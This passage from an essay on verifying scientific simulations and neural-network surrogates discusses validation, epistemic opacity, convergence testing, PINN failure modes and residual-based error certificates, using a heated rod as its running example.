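where k is the conductivity and b the strength of the side losses. Under the sine-shaped heating, the temperature is π²/(kπ² + b) times sin(πx). Measurements with that heating can therefore reveal only the combined quantity kπ² + b. A rod with k = 1 and no side losses gives exactly the same temperatures, at every point, as one with k = 0.1 and b = 8.88. Yet if the heating is even, with f = 8, the first rod reaches 1.00 in the middle and the second only 0.88. More thermometers would not help as long as the heating keeps the same shape.

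Practitioners reply that they have only claimed to validate models for a stated use, not to prove them true. An engineer who will only heat the rod in the sine shape can use either set of numbers, but one who needs to predict the evenly heated rod to within 5% has to run an experiment with even heating to find out which set to reject. On this view, the objection of Oreskes and her colleagues is mostly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection in the same way, as a worry that the term "validity", which properly applies to logical arguments, might make people overconfident.

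The reply works well when the measurements cover the intended use, but engineers turn to simulation largely to avoid making all those measurements. *Validation of Simulations*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, describes the usual practice as validating at selected points and then asking how good the predictions are between and beyond them. A smooth system may give few surprises between the points, but beyond them the possibility that a different model fits the same data again becomes a practical concern, and redefining validation does not remove it.

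According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker complains that much model evaluation sets simulation output beside observations with little argument about what the match shows. It is more useful to ask, as she does, whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. By that standard, the match under sine-shaped heating is almost no evidence that the rod has no side losses, since a rod with large losses would have matched equally well. The order-of-accuracy test does much better as a test of code, because most mistakes that affect the answer would keep the error from shrinking at the expected rate.

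### Trusting a computation that nobody can follow

A person with a pencil can check every step of the four-piece rod calculation, but not every step of a large simulation. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does more in one second than a person could check in 30 million years at one operation a second.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if that person could not know them all, given the limits of human beings. Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles in *Grounds for trust*. The computer may discard the steps as it goes, so that people have no access to them, or people may have the full record but be unable to check it in any reasonable time. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified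 in believing the results of a weather simulation.

Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, blames opacity on bad programming. He argues that well-designed software need not be opaque, because it consists of modules that people can understand and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek answer that good design also creates some opacity, because a module is supposed to hide its inner details from the programmers who use it. Newman is right that modules make mistakes easier to find, but someone who understands every module still hasn't followed the billions of operations in a particular run.

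Durán and Formanek's solution, *computational reliabilism*, drops the requirement that scientists follow a simulation's steps. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Likewise, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

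Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement among different models, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation strong evidence because it rests on mathematics, and expert knowledge weak evidence on its own.

Agreement among models needs more caution than Durán and Formanek give it. They cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that tracked individual people and one that tracked populations linked by travel. Both put the peak at nearly the same time, although the population-based simulation had 5 to 10% more of the population infected. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing. But the modellers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those could have shifted both peaks together.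 Roy similarly objects to checking one program against another, because programs derived from the same earlier methods may share those methods' faults.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado raise a harder objection to views that rest trust in simulations on something other than evidence about the simulations themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want an account of how a scientist who trusts an opaque simulation differs from someone who believes in a mechanical oracle. Goldman's original theory doesn't help much, because it doesn't require the believer to have any reason to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement, so a researcher who trusts a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

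The rod program suggests that the chain can at least reach something a person can check. Nobody would follow a run with a million pieces, but anyone with some calculus can follow the Taylor expansion, which applies to every sufficiently smooth temperature curve, and see whether the measured order agrees with it. By contrast, someone who trusts an oracle has only its past answers to go on. So a reliable process can justify belief without anyone following its steps, provided that people can examine the evidence of its reliability and that evidence covers the case at hand.

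Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning, which adds a different kind of opacity, about what a network has learned. He groups the evidence into three kinds: evidence about technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data; evidence about whether the system draws on established science; and evidence from scrutiny by the wider scientific community. His account does not depend on whether a trained model has anything equivalent to the order-of-accuracy test.

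His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, and they took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that the score does not justify any belief about whether a person is a criminal. Crime is a social and legal category, and nothing in criminology connects it to the distance between someone's eyes.

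Most readers will agree with Durán's verdict, but it raises a problem for the theory. If the network really were right about 95% of the time for everyone, a plain reliabilist would have to accept its answers, whatever criminologists thought. Durán avoids this by treating reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. He doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Knowledge from outside the data can then serve as evidence about cases nobody has tested.

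The theory therefore depends heavily on the choice of range. The rule that divides the heating by π² is perfectly reliable for sine-shaped heatings and unreliable for others, so it makes no sense to call it reliable without saying for which heatings. Durán accepts that reliability can be local. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark it matched the best judgment of local doctors in only a fraction of cases. He also concedes that he has no general method for weighing conflicting kinds of evidence.

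Humphreys has also pointed out that a process that is right in nearly every case can still make mistakes with grave consequences. A forecasting system that is accurate on 999 days out of 1,000 counts as reliable by any ordinary measure, even if a hurricane reaches a city on the day it gets wrong.

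## Why solver tests do not carry over to a trained model

The order-of-accuracy test can expose a mistake in the rod program because theory gives the rate of improvement before anyone runs it. Most trained networks have no such rate, and a good score on test data does not make up for the lack. The argument has three premises:

1. Verifying a program means comparing it with something fixed beforehand.
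2. For an equation solver, that is the equation and a predicted rate at which the error shrinks.
3. A trained network usually has neither.

If they hold, a low test error cannot do the work of a convergence test.

The first premise is true, but a network's architecture, data and loss are fixed before training. After training, the weights define an exact formula, and a tester can check that a program evaluates it correctly. This is literally code verification, but a network with random weights would pass too. Neither those fixed choices nor this check determines what the formula should give for a new heating pattern.

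The second premise holds for smooth solutions on fine enough grids, with the exceptions that Roy listed.

Solver tests do not carry over to trained models because these models have no convergence rate to test. Some, such as ECMWF's AIFS, also have no equation, but this is not true of all of them. A surrogate has an equation indirectly, because the simulation behind its training data solves one, and a network trained on the residual has the equation in its loss.

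Test error is a weak substitute because it is a single number. The rod program had a small error on a fine grid despite its faulty loop, and a network with a low test error could also contain a mistake. Jakeman and colleagues call evaluation on test data alone "insufficient" because it does not show how the error changes as developers add data or enlarge the model.

### Three parts of the error

Suppose a modeller wants only the temperature in the middle of the rod, and predicts it by multiplying the heating there by one adjustable weight, c. Half of the heating patterns are π² sin(πx) and half are uniform heating with f = 8. The correct temperature is 1 for both. The sine pattern needs c = 0.101 and the uniform one needs c = 0.125, so no single weight is exact for both. The smallest possible root-mean-square error is 10.4%, at c = 0.111. This is the *approximation error*, the error of the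 best model that the chosen form allows.

Suppose the modeller has only four examples, and three of them happen to be sine patterns. The best fit to those four is c = 0.106, and its error over the full mix is 11.4%. The extra 1.0 point is the *sampling error*. If the search for c also stops early, at 0.09, the error rises to 21.3%, and the additional 9.9 points are the *optimisation error*. *Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs) as intelligent computing technique* (2024) describes the same three-way split but calls the sampling error "estimation error".

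A larger model reduces the approximation error. In this example, a second weight for the heating a quarter of the way along the rod would fit both patterns exactly. More data reduces the sampling error. Neither reliably reduces the optimisation error, though this example need not have any, because a short formula gives the best c. Jakeman and colleagues note that polynomial models also have none beyond rounding, but neural networks often have a substantial amount.

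### A floor that looks like a bug

Optimisation error can spoil a convergence test even if the code is perfect. Take an invented network whose sampling error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, N, while training always leaves an error of 0.01:

error = 0.08/√(N/100) + 0.01

For N = 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 the error is 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. A tester who expects four times the data to halve the error would see it fall by factors of only 1.8, 1.67 and 1.5, even though nothing is broken. The tester would get the same four errors if training worked perfectly but a mistake in the data-handling code added 0.01 to every temperature and the sampling errors also ran high. In the rod program, a floor of 0.01 would point to a mistake, because in theory the error should keep shrinking until rounding error dominates.

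Richardson extrapolation fails here too. If the true temperature is 1 and all the networks overpredict it, the last two give 1.03 and 1.02. With an expected improvement factor of 2, the estimated error of the better network is (1.03 − 1.02)/(2 − 1) = 0.01. Its true error is 0.02, because the extrapolation captures only the part of the error that shrinks.

Floors like this do occur. *The Neural Network Approach to Inverse Problems in Differential Equations* (2019) derives that when a network is combined with a grid method, the error falls as expected until the optimisation error dominates, then levels off. In the experiments of *Multi-stage Neural Networks* (2023), a network's error in fitting a known function stayed about the same with more units, layers or data, and two quite different optimisers reached the same plateau.

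### Different diagnoses of the same failure

Research on *physics-informed neural networks* (PINNs) shows that the cause of a floor can be hard to find. A PINN represents the solution of one particular problem and is trained to minimize the residual at selected points, called collocation points.

In *Scaling Laws and Pathologies of Single-Layer PINNs*, Chaudhry (2026) trained single-layer networks with 16 to 1,024 units on the rod equation with heating sin(πx), using five random starts for each width. Approximation theory suggests the error could fall as the width to the power −0.5 or faster. The measured exponent was about 0.06 for networks using tanh, a smooth function, and 0.01 for those using ReLU, which has a kink. But the tanh exponent was uncertain by ±0.4, so the study can't rule out the theoretical rate.

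Chaudhry blames optimisation in both cases, but this seems doubtful for ReLU. A ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, so its computed second derivative is zero at almost every point, whatever the weights. The residual f + u″ is then just f, and no optimiser can reduce it. The tanh networks reached errors of about 0.001, which the grid program matches with 29 pieces, while the ReLU networks were off by about 100%. An error that large shows that something is badly wrong with ReLU, but the two exponents are too close to show whether the cause is an unsuitable design or an imperfect search.

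PINNs also fail on some simple equations whose solutions they can represent. On the convection equation, which carries a pattern along at constant speed, a PINN can reach a low loss and still predict almost zero nearly everywhere. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this failure to the usual 32-bit arithmetic, which made the optimiser's stopping rule take effect too early. When they switched a failed network to 64-bit numbers and continued training, the loss fell slightly and the error fell steeply. The failure therefore came at least partly from a software setting, although researchers had generally thought the optimiser was trapped in a poor solution.

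Andersen and Matsubara (2026) disagree in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*. They plotted the residual and found it small at the collocation points but large between them. On the wave equation, 64-bit training had succeeded with 10,201 points but failed when they used only 144. It worked again after they added a penalty on steep changes in the residual around each point. The penalty also fixed the convection failure with 32-bit numbers. Since either 64-bit numbers or the penalty can remove that failure, a successful repair does not identify a single cause.

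Andersen and Matsubara suggest comparing the loss at the collocation points with the loss at many other points. If only the first is low, the network has overfitted. On another standard problem, the Allen–Cahn equation, both losses stalled together, which suggested an optimisation difficulty, and 64-bit arithmetic did help in that case.

Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, add the architecture as a possible cause. They modelled sound waves in molten metal at 475 kHz, using 136 values from a conventional simulation to help train the networks. Five established network designs failed even with 64-bit numbers and a better optimiser, while the new shallow design they proposed reached errors of around 1%. These results are medians over five random starts, and some individual runs of the established designs did better. Modelling the vibrations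 of a beam was harder, and they needed the new design, the better optimiser and the higher precision together.

### Refining the grid of a neural operator

*Neural operators* are networks that turn one whole function into another, such as a heating curve into a temperature curve. Many of them can run on grids of different sizes, so the grid-refinement test can be run on them, but a network can pass it and still be wrong.

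For the rod, the exact temperature is a weighted sum, or integral, of the heating:

u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

Here G(x, y) is the temperature at x caused by a unit of heat at y. Suppose training has produced a neural operator that uses 0.9·G instead of G, and so predicts temperatures 10% too low. A program evaluates the integral by adding up values at grid points. For the sine-shaped heating, with grid spacings of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, it computes temperatures of 0.9074, 0.9019 and 0.9005 at the middle of the rod. The difference between successive answers shrinks by a factor of about four, as it should for a second-order method. Richardson extrapolation puts the error of the last answer at about 0.0005. The true error is 0.0995, because the answers are converging to 0.9 instead of 1.

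*Neural Operator* (2021) bounds the total error by the sum of a discretisation error and an approximation error. With the weights fixed, refining the grid shrinks only the discretisation error. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) accordingly defines convergence as approaching the network's own continuous version, at a rate that depends on the integration method. A convergence test is still worth running because it can find mistakes in the code that evaluates the network.

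Developers also train a network on one grid and use it on another, which introduces a different error because the weights depend on the training grid. *Operator Learning* (2025), a survey of the statistical theory, calls this the more relevant error. It cites bounds for the linear core of one popular design, the Fourier neural operator, when training uses a finite grid and evaluation uses full resolution. An analysis for two finite grids, which practitioners would need, was still missing.

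### Rates that depend on the number of examples

A theorem could restore the missing test if it predicted how fast the error of a trained network falls as the number of examples, n, grows. *A short tour of operator learning theory* (Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen, 2026) surveys the proven results. The best are for *holomorphic* operators, whose outputs depend extremely smoothly on their inputs. One example is the map from conductivity to temperature in some heat-flow problems. With noisy data, the proven rate approaches n^(−1/2) as the inputs and outputs become smoother. Faster rates are possible without noise, but the main theorem covers specially constructed networks in which only the last layer trains freely. Both theorems assume that training finds the lowest possible loss, so they leave out the optimisation error.

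For less smooth operators, the guarantees are much weaker. If we know only that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionate change in the output, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than some power of log n, where n is the number of training examples. If the error were proportional to 1/log n, going from 100 examples to 10,000 would halve it, and halving it again would take 100 million examples.

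For polynomials and certain kernel methods, if n weights can reach some accuracy, about n examples are enough to find those weights. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that this is not true in general of neural networks. A small network can produce a narrow spike, so two such networks may agree at every sampled point and differ in between. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) extended the result to neural operators in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. However quickly the error could fall as weights are added, the best guaranteed rate for root-mean-square error with n examples is n^(−1/2), so four times the data at best halves the guaranteed error. For the largest error over a whole set of inputs, no rate that is a power of n can be guaranteed.

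Particular problems can do better than these worst cases. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) suggests that published experiments often converge faster than general theory allows because their inputs vary in only a few ways. This faster convergence is good for users but doesn't help a tester much. The Taylor expansion for the rod gives the actual size of the leading error, so a program whose error differs from it is suspect. A learning theorem usually gives only a limit on the error for a whole class of problems. A network can stay within that limit despite a bug, or exceed it because the real problem falls outside the class.

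Some theory does account for training. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (2026) describes a result for wide two-layer neural operators trained by gradient descent. Their error falls at the best possible rate, n^(−r/(2r+b)), where r reflects the smoothness of the target and b the complexity of the problem. But to use this rate as a test, the tester has to know r and b. With b = 1, the exponent is 1/3 if r = 1 and 1/4 if r = 1/2. A tester who assumes r = 1 and measures 1/4 could therefore be seeing a bug or a target less smooth than assumed.

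### What developers can do instead

Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests even without a known rate, because steady improvement is still some evidence. *PINNsur* (2026), on equations over curved surfaces, does this by treating network weights like the pieces of a grid. It counts the method as convergent if the error falls systematically as the number of weights grows. This is the third of Roy's four tests, and the rod program with the faulty loop passed it too. The test is also harder to set up for a network. Halving the spacing is a standard step for a grid, but there is no general rule for how much wider or deeper a network should become as the data grow.

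Their other recommendations help to separate the possible causes of an error. Developers should start with manufactured problems, which give a network exact training pairs without the grid error of a simulation. The tester then measures the error on other pairs. These must include different shapes of heating, because otherwise the rule that divides the heating by π² would pass again. Even then, the tester has to decide what error is acceptable, because no theory gives the expected error.

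Developers should repeat the training both from different random starts and with different samples of data. If the errors range from 1% to 8%, a single run's 1% was partly luck. Close agreement is less informative, because all the runs may share a fault. Xu and colleagues trained 2,000 networks from different random starts on the convection equation using 32-bit numbers, and all of them failed.

A cleverer test uses a network as the exact solution. The developer gives a network random weights, records its outputs for many inputs, and trains a second network of the same design on those records. The second network can represent the first exactly, so the approximation error is zero, and plentiful data keep the sampling error small. A large remaining error must then come from the optimisation or from a bug. Jakeman and colleagues suggest comparing either the weights or the predictions of the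 two networks. Comparing predictions is safer, because swapping two units within a layer changes the list of weights but not the function. The test can still miss problems. A mistake in code that both networks use may cancel out, and a random network may be much easier to learn than the flow of a glacier.

For a particular application, the same tests should use realistic problems and verification data chosen for it. If a full convergence study would take too many resources, Jakeman and colleagues advise concentrating on the exact model size and amount of data the developer intends to use. This gives a useful estimate of the error in the tested conditions, but doesn't show how far the model is from the best it could do.

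### Models and code that can still be tested

Some learned models can still be tested for convergence. Jakeman and colleagues say this is feasible now for polynomial expansions, some operator-learning methods and *Gaussian processes*, which predict a value from nearby examples and also estimate the uncertainty. With a polynomial expansion, linear algebra finds the best coefficients directly, without a search that could stall. If the function is known to be smooth enough, theory also predicts how the error should fall as terms and data are added, so a program whose error falls more slowly is worth investigating.

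This is an exception for surrogates with a few inputs, such as one that predicts a wing's drag from its angle and speed. An engineer who needs a verifiable surrogate has good reason to try these methods before a neural network. But ordinary Gaussian processes require too much computation on large datasets, and a weather model has to take in the state of the whole atmosphere. The exception therefore covers few of the models that have replaced entire simulations.

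A second objection is that most of the code around a network is ordinary software. Testers can check that it reads files in the right order and correctly converts units and multiplies matrices. They can even apply an order-of-accuracy test to part of the training code. The training code computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a tester can estimate the same slope by moving the weight a small step in both directions. Halving the step should reduce the difference between the computed and estimated slopes by a factor of four, until rounding interferes. The test can catch mistakes that would otherwise look like poor optimisation.

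The objection is correct, so the argument applies only to the weights. Jakeman and colleagues point out that code coverage means less for these models because they relearn their decision logic each time they are trained. Retraining can replace every weight without changing any code, so the software tests will still pass even if the new network is worse.

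## Checking a single answer against known equations

Even if nobody can verify a network in general, a user may be able to check a single answer it gives. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work, regardless of who or what suggested them. Many physical equations are also slow to solve but easy to test a proposed solution against. People can therefore have good reason to trust an answer even if they don't trust the method that produced it.

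### From the residual to the error

Suppose a network proposes a temperature curve v(x) for the rod, and the curve is zero at both ends. Its residual is r = f + v″. Since the true temperature u satisfies f = −u″, the residual is also −(u − v)″. So the error e = u − v obeys

−e″ = r, with e(0) = e(1) = 0

The error satisfies the rod's heat balance with the residual in place of the heater, so it is the temperature that the residual would produce if it were a heating pattern.

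Writing the residual as a sum of the waves sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on shows how large that temperature can be. Applying −d²/dx² to sin(nπx) multiplies it by n²π², which is called an *eigenvalue* of the operator. The error is therefore the same sum with each wave divided by its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is π², so the root-mean-square error is at most the root-mean-square residual divided by π². The user can calculate this bound without knowing the exact temperature or how the network works. For example, if the root-mean-square residual is 0.05, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05/9.87, or about 0.0051.

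The same argument covers any linear problem Au = b with a unique solution. The residual r = b − Av equals A(u − v), so

‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖r‖

where ‖A⁻¹‖, the size of the inverse operator, is the largest factor by which A⁻¹ can magnify anything. For the rod it is 1/π². There is also a version for the largest error at any point. Even heating of 8 gives the rod a peak temperature of 1, so a residual that never exceeds R in size allows an error of at most R/8.

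This test exposes the faulty neural operator that passed the grid-refinement test despite predicting temperatures 10% too low. For the sine-shaped heating, the operator's residual is 0.1π² sin(πx). Dividing by π² gives 0.1 sin(πx), which is exactly the operator's error.

### Where the bound stops being useful

The bound is set by the worst kind of residual, and networks often produce a different kind. Suppose the network's curve differs from the truth by 0.001·sin(50πx), a ripple too small to notice on a plot. Differentiating twice multiplies the ripple's size by 2,500π², so the residual reaches 24.7, more than twice the strongest heating. The bound then allows a root-mean-square error of up to 1.8, although the actual error is 0.0007. So while a small residual guarantees a good answer, the answer can also be good when the residual is large.

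Systems that change over time can have a more serious problem. Suppose small errors grow at rate L, and the network's answer violates the equation by at most ε at every moment. The size of the error, E, then obeys E′ ≤ L·E + ε. If it starts at zero,

E(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With L = 1, the limit is 1.7ε at t = 1, 147ε at t = 5 and about 22,000ε at t = 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 at t = 10 would require the residual to stay below about 0.0000005. Conventional simulations of such systems have the same problem, because their grid and rounding errors also grow.

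The error bound depends heavily on the choice of growth rate. Many earlier bounds used a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much the velocities of two nearby states can differ. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use a one-sided constant, which measures only how fast the states move apart. Two points on a spinning disc have different velocities but stay the same distance apart, so rotation adds to the Lipschitz constant but not to the one-sided constant. In one of their tests, the states rotated at a rate of 20 and separated at a rate of only 0.35. The network's final error was 0.00057. The one-sided bound was 0.023, about 40 times the actual error, while the Lipschitz bound was 57 million.

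If nearby states move closer together, L is negative and the limit on the error never exceeds ε/|L|, however long the calculation runs. The same residual can therefore guarantee a small error for a cooling piece of metal but not for a chaotic flow.

### Certificates for physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network (PINN) trains on the residual, but a low loss does not guarantee a small residual everywhere, because the loss covers only the collocation points. Andersen and Matsubara found networks whose residuals were large between those points. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, give an extreme example in which the equation is f(x) = 0 and the proposed solution is zero at every collocation point but rises to 1 in between. Its loss is zero and its largest error is 1, however many points there are. They prove that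 such an error cannot persist alongside zero loss as the points fill the region, provided the slopes of the proposed solutions stay below a fixed limit.

To certify one trained network, Mukherjee and colleagues use software that computes a guaranteed limit on the residual over a whole region, not just at sampled points. They then multiply that limit by a constant for the equation, like the rod's 1/8. For a Poisson equation on a square, the limit was 0.0321 for the residual and 0.00002 for the error at the edges. Adding one eighth of the residual limit to the edge limit gives a certified limit of 0.00403 on the network's error, compared with an actual error of 0.0018.

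The certified error was at most about three times the measured error on all five partial differential equations, but up to about 360 times the measured error on a two-variable oscillator.

Certifying the Poisson residual took 45 minutes because the check covers every point of a continuous region. The exact solution peaks at only 0.051, so the guaranteed error bound was about 8% of the peak. A conventional grid solver that divides each side into five pieces has 16 unknowns and is at least as accurate at its grid points as this network. The method shows that certificates are possible, but on this problem it is not a practical alternative to a conventional solver.

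Other researchers avoid some of that work. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) bases its certificate on a finite set of equations, like the three for the four-piece rod. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) relates a complicated region to a simpler one, where a fast conventional solver helps turn the residual into upper and lower limits on the error. This method works for any approximation whose residual can be evaluated, whether or not it came from a network.

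### Letting a network make the first guess

A cheaper way to keep the check is to leave the solver in charge. An *iterative* solver starts from a guess and improves it round by round. After each round it computes the residual of the grid equations, and it stops when

‖b − Av‖ / ‖b‖ < tolerance

The first guess is normally zero or an earlier solution. In a *warm start*, a network supplies the first guess, and the stopping test stays the same.

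The four-piece rod shows how much this can save. One simple method recomputes each temperature from its two neighbours, and under the sine-shaped heating every round multiplies the residual by 0.707. To reach a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the method needs 40 rounds if it starts from zero and 27 if it starts from a network's guess that is 1% below the grid solution everywhere. For a tolerance of 10⁻¹², it needs 80 and 67. The network saves 13 rounds both times, which is about a third of the work at the looser tolerance but only a sixth at the tighter one. *FEVessel* (2026), which applies warm starts to pressure vessels, derives the same general rule, that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the initial residual.

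The stopping test covers only the grid equations, so the engineer must still estimate the grid error separately.

Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues (2025), in *NOWS*, tested warm starts on several kinds of problem and reported time savings of 25 to 90%. The largest savings were for stretched plates with irregular holes, where the solver ran about ten times faster. They also simulated a rising plume of smoke, using a network trained on a 64×64 grid to start a solver on a 256×256 grid. The average time fell from 295 to 94 seconds, and all 150 runs converged.

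These times exclude generating the data and training the network. Eshaghi and colleagues also left combinations with multigrid methods for future research. Multigrid methods work on several grids at once and are common in large production codes. The time saved could be smaller for many users if measured against an efficient baseline, as McGreivy and Hakim's standard requires.

In the linear problems these solvers handle, a poor guess slows the solver but does not change the answer. For nonlinear problems, solvers often use Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves that, and repeats. It converges quickly from a good guess but may not converge at all from a poor one.

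Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers*, show that a network with a low test error can still give a solver a poor starting guess. They stretched a simulated block of nearly incompressible material by ten different amounts. The network's average error was only about 0.1%, but the solver converged from its guesses in only two of the ten cases. After they trained the network further to lower the material's elastic energy, the solver converged in nine cases, and with an extra smoothing step it converged in all ten.

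A two-dimensional version revealed the cause. The predicted shape looked right, but in places the network had squeezed the material to 40% of its original volume. In the correct solution, no part shrank below about 80%. These small regions gave the linear approximation negative eigenvalues, which the usual fast solver cannot handle. This error resembles the ripple in the rod, which hardly affects the temperature but greatly changes its second derivative.

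When the warm starts worked, they saved a lot of time. For fluid in a box with a moving lid, Oh and colleagues cut the time from 920 to 84 seconds. On a finer grid for the block, with 6.4 million unknowns, the solver ran 4.1 times faster at a moderate stretch and 5.4 times faster at the largest. Preparing the network took 4.2 hours of simulation on 64 processor cores and 42 hours of training on a graphics processor. If an hour on either machine counts the same as an hour of solving, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after roughly 190 to 410 runs.

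In the failed cases the solver never met its stopping test, so the user would know it hadn't found an answer. A user of the network alone would have received a plausible shape and no warning. Even when the solver meets the test, it may have found a solution other than the one the engineer wanted, because a nonlinear equation can have several. Both 2 and −2 satisfy x² = 4, and a compressed column can buckle to either side. The first guess can determine which solution the solver finds, and a small residual doesn't show that it is the right one.

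### Learned preconditioners

A network can also act as a preconditioner, which helps the solver in every iteration. *Learning Sparse Approximate Inverse Preconditioners for Conjugate Gradient Solvers on GPUs* (2025) reports that all the methods it compared did worse on a heat problem with a material density outside the training range. If the solver runs until its answer passes the residual test, a worse preconditioner makes it slower without making the answer less accurate.

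In *Learning to Discover Iterative Spectral Algorithms* (2026), a network designs a polynomial preconditioner that cuts the number of rounds by about a factor of ten at a strict tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. But the polynomial has degree 11, so each round takes 11 extra multiplications by the matrix, and the total number of matrix multiplications may be about the same as before.

Training also adds computation. The networks in *Graph Neural Multilevel Preconditioners for Iterative Solvers* (2026) need training for each new matrix, which makes sense only if the user will solve many problems with that matrix. *BandPC* (2026) also mentions the heavy computation required for training in its survey of the field, although it cites one learned method that generalised well across matrices with up to five million rows.

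A network inside the solver's loop can also keep the solver from converging. Oh and colleagues used a network to correct the guess before every Newton step. In a small test problem with an imperfectly trained network, each Newton step brought the residual down to about 10⁻⁸, and the next correction pushed it back above 10⁻⁴. The solver never reached a strict tolerance, but it would have if the network had supplied only the first guess.

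### Returning to the full solver

Another design uses the network's answer if its residual is small enough and runs the full solver otherwise. The error bound gives the threshold. If an engineer needs the rod's temperature to within 0.01 (root mean square), the residual must be below 0.01π², or about 0.099.

The time saved depends on how often the check fails. Suppose the full solver takes 100 seconds and the network and its check take 2. If 10% of the answers fail, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 seconds. If conditions change and 80% fail, it rises to 82 seconds. An unlucky user waits 102 seconds, slightly longer than without the network, so a system with a deadline has to leave time for the full solver. (Fallback controllers in deployed systems face a similar constraint.)

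The arrangement also needs a solver that works when the network fails. In the two-dimensional tests by Oh and colleagues, plain Newton iteration converged for all seven amounts of stretch, in 107 to 211 iterations. With a warm start from an earlier network design, it converged for only two, in five and six iterations. A program that returned to the plain solver after each failure would have solved all seven.

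When a good answer has a large residual, the program returns to the solver unnecessarily. The ripple of 0.001 in the rod would cause this. For a linear problem, the program can reduce the wasted computation by using the rejected answer as the solver's first guess.

### Building a constraint into the network

Developers can guarantee some properties before a network produces any answer. For the rod with ice baths at its ends, they can use x(1 − x)·N(x) as the predicted temperature, where N(x) is the network's output. This is zero at both ends whatever weights the network learns. This is called a *hard constraint*, whereas a penalty in the loss is a *soft* one that the trained network may still violate. Mukherjee and colleagues used a hard constraint for an equation whose solution repeats in space. They fed the network sin(πx) and cos(πx) instead of x, so its output had to repeat too.

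Conservation laws can work the same way. Suppose a rod is insulated so that no heat enters or leaves, and is divided into equal pieces. The network predicts how much heat flows between each pair of neighbouring pieces, rather than the new temperatures. The program subtracts each flow from one piece and adds it to the next. The total heat then stays constant, apart from rounding, for any weights and any starting temperatures.

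Jakeman and colleagues recommend using known conservation laws to guide the choice of model. Unlike a residual check, such a constraint needs no test when the model runs, and developers can use it even if they know the conservation law but not the full equation. However, it guarantees much less. For example, a network that always predicts zero heat flow conserves heat, but it also predicts that a rod that is hot at one end will stay that way forever.

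### Models with no residual to check

A residual check needs an equation that someone can evaluate at the proposed answer. No such equation exists for a driver's decision to brake. Equations do exist for the weather, but they describe rates of change at each moment, while ECMWF's learned model AIFS moves forward six hours in one step.

Suppose a cooling object's temperature obeys u′ = −u, with time in hours, and starts at 1. A perfect six-hour model predicts the exact temperature after six hours, which is 0.0025. The average rate of change between the two values is −0.17, but the equation requires −1 at the start and −0.0025 at the end, so the perfect prediction seems to violate the equation at both times. Checking it properly would require computing the temperatures in between, which is the simulation the model was meant to replace. Forecasters can still check quantities such as the total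 mass of the air, but many wrong forecasts would pass.

AIFS learns from analyses, which are corrected with new measurements every few hours. The physical model's equations do not describe those corrections, so even a perfect prediction of the next analysis would leave a residual in the equations. AI-DOP, ECMWF's prototype that forecasts from raw measurements, advances an internal representation of the atmosphere that cannot be put into the equations directly.

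Even where the check works, the equation may not describe the real system. Suppose a real rod loses heat through its sides, with the loss coefficient b equal to 1. Under the sine-shaped heating, its middle temperature is 0.908. A network that predicts sin(πx) has zero residual in −u″ = f, but its prediction is 10% too hot. Another network, trained on thermometer readings, might predict the correct 0.908·sin(πx). Its root-mean-square residual would be 0.64, more than six times the threshold of 0.099, so the program would reject the correct prediction and run the full solver, which would return the incorrect sin(πx).

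## Accuracy on past data and in unprecedented conditions

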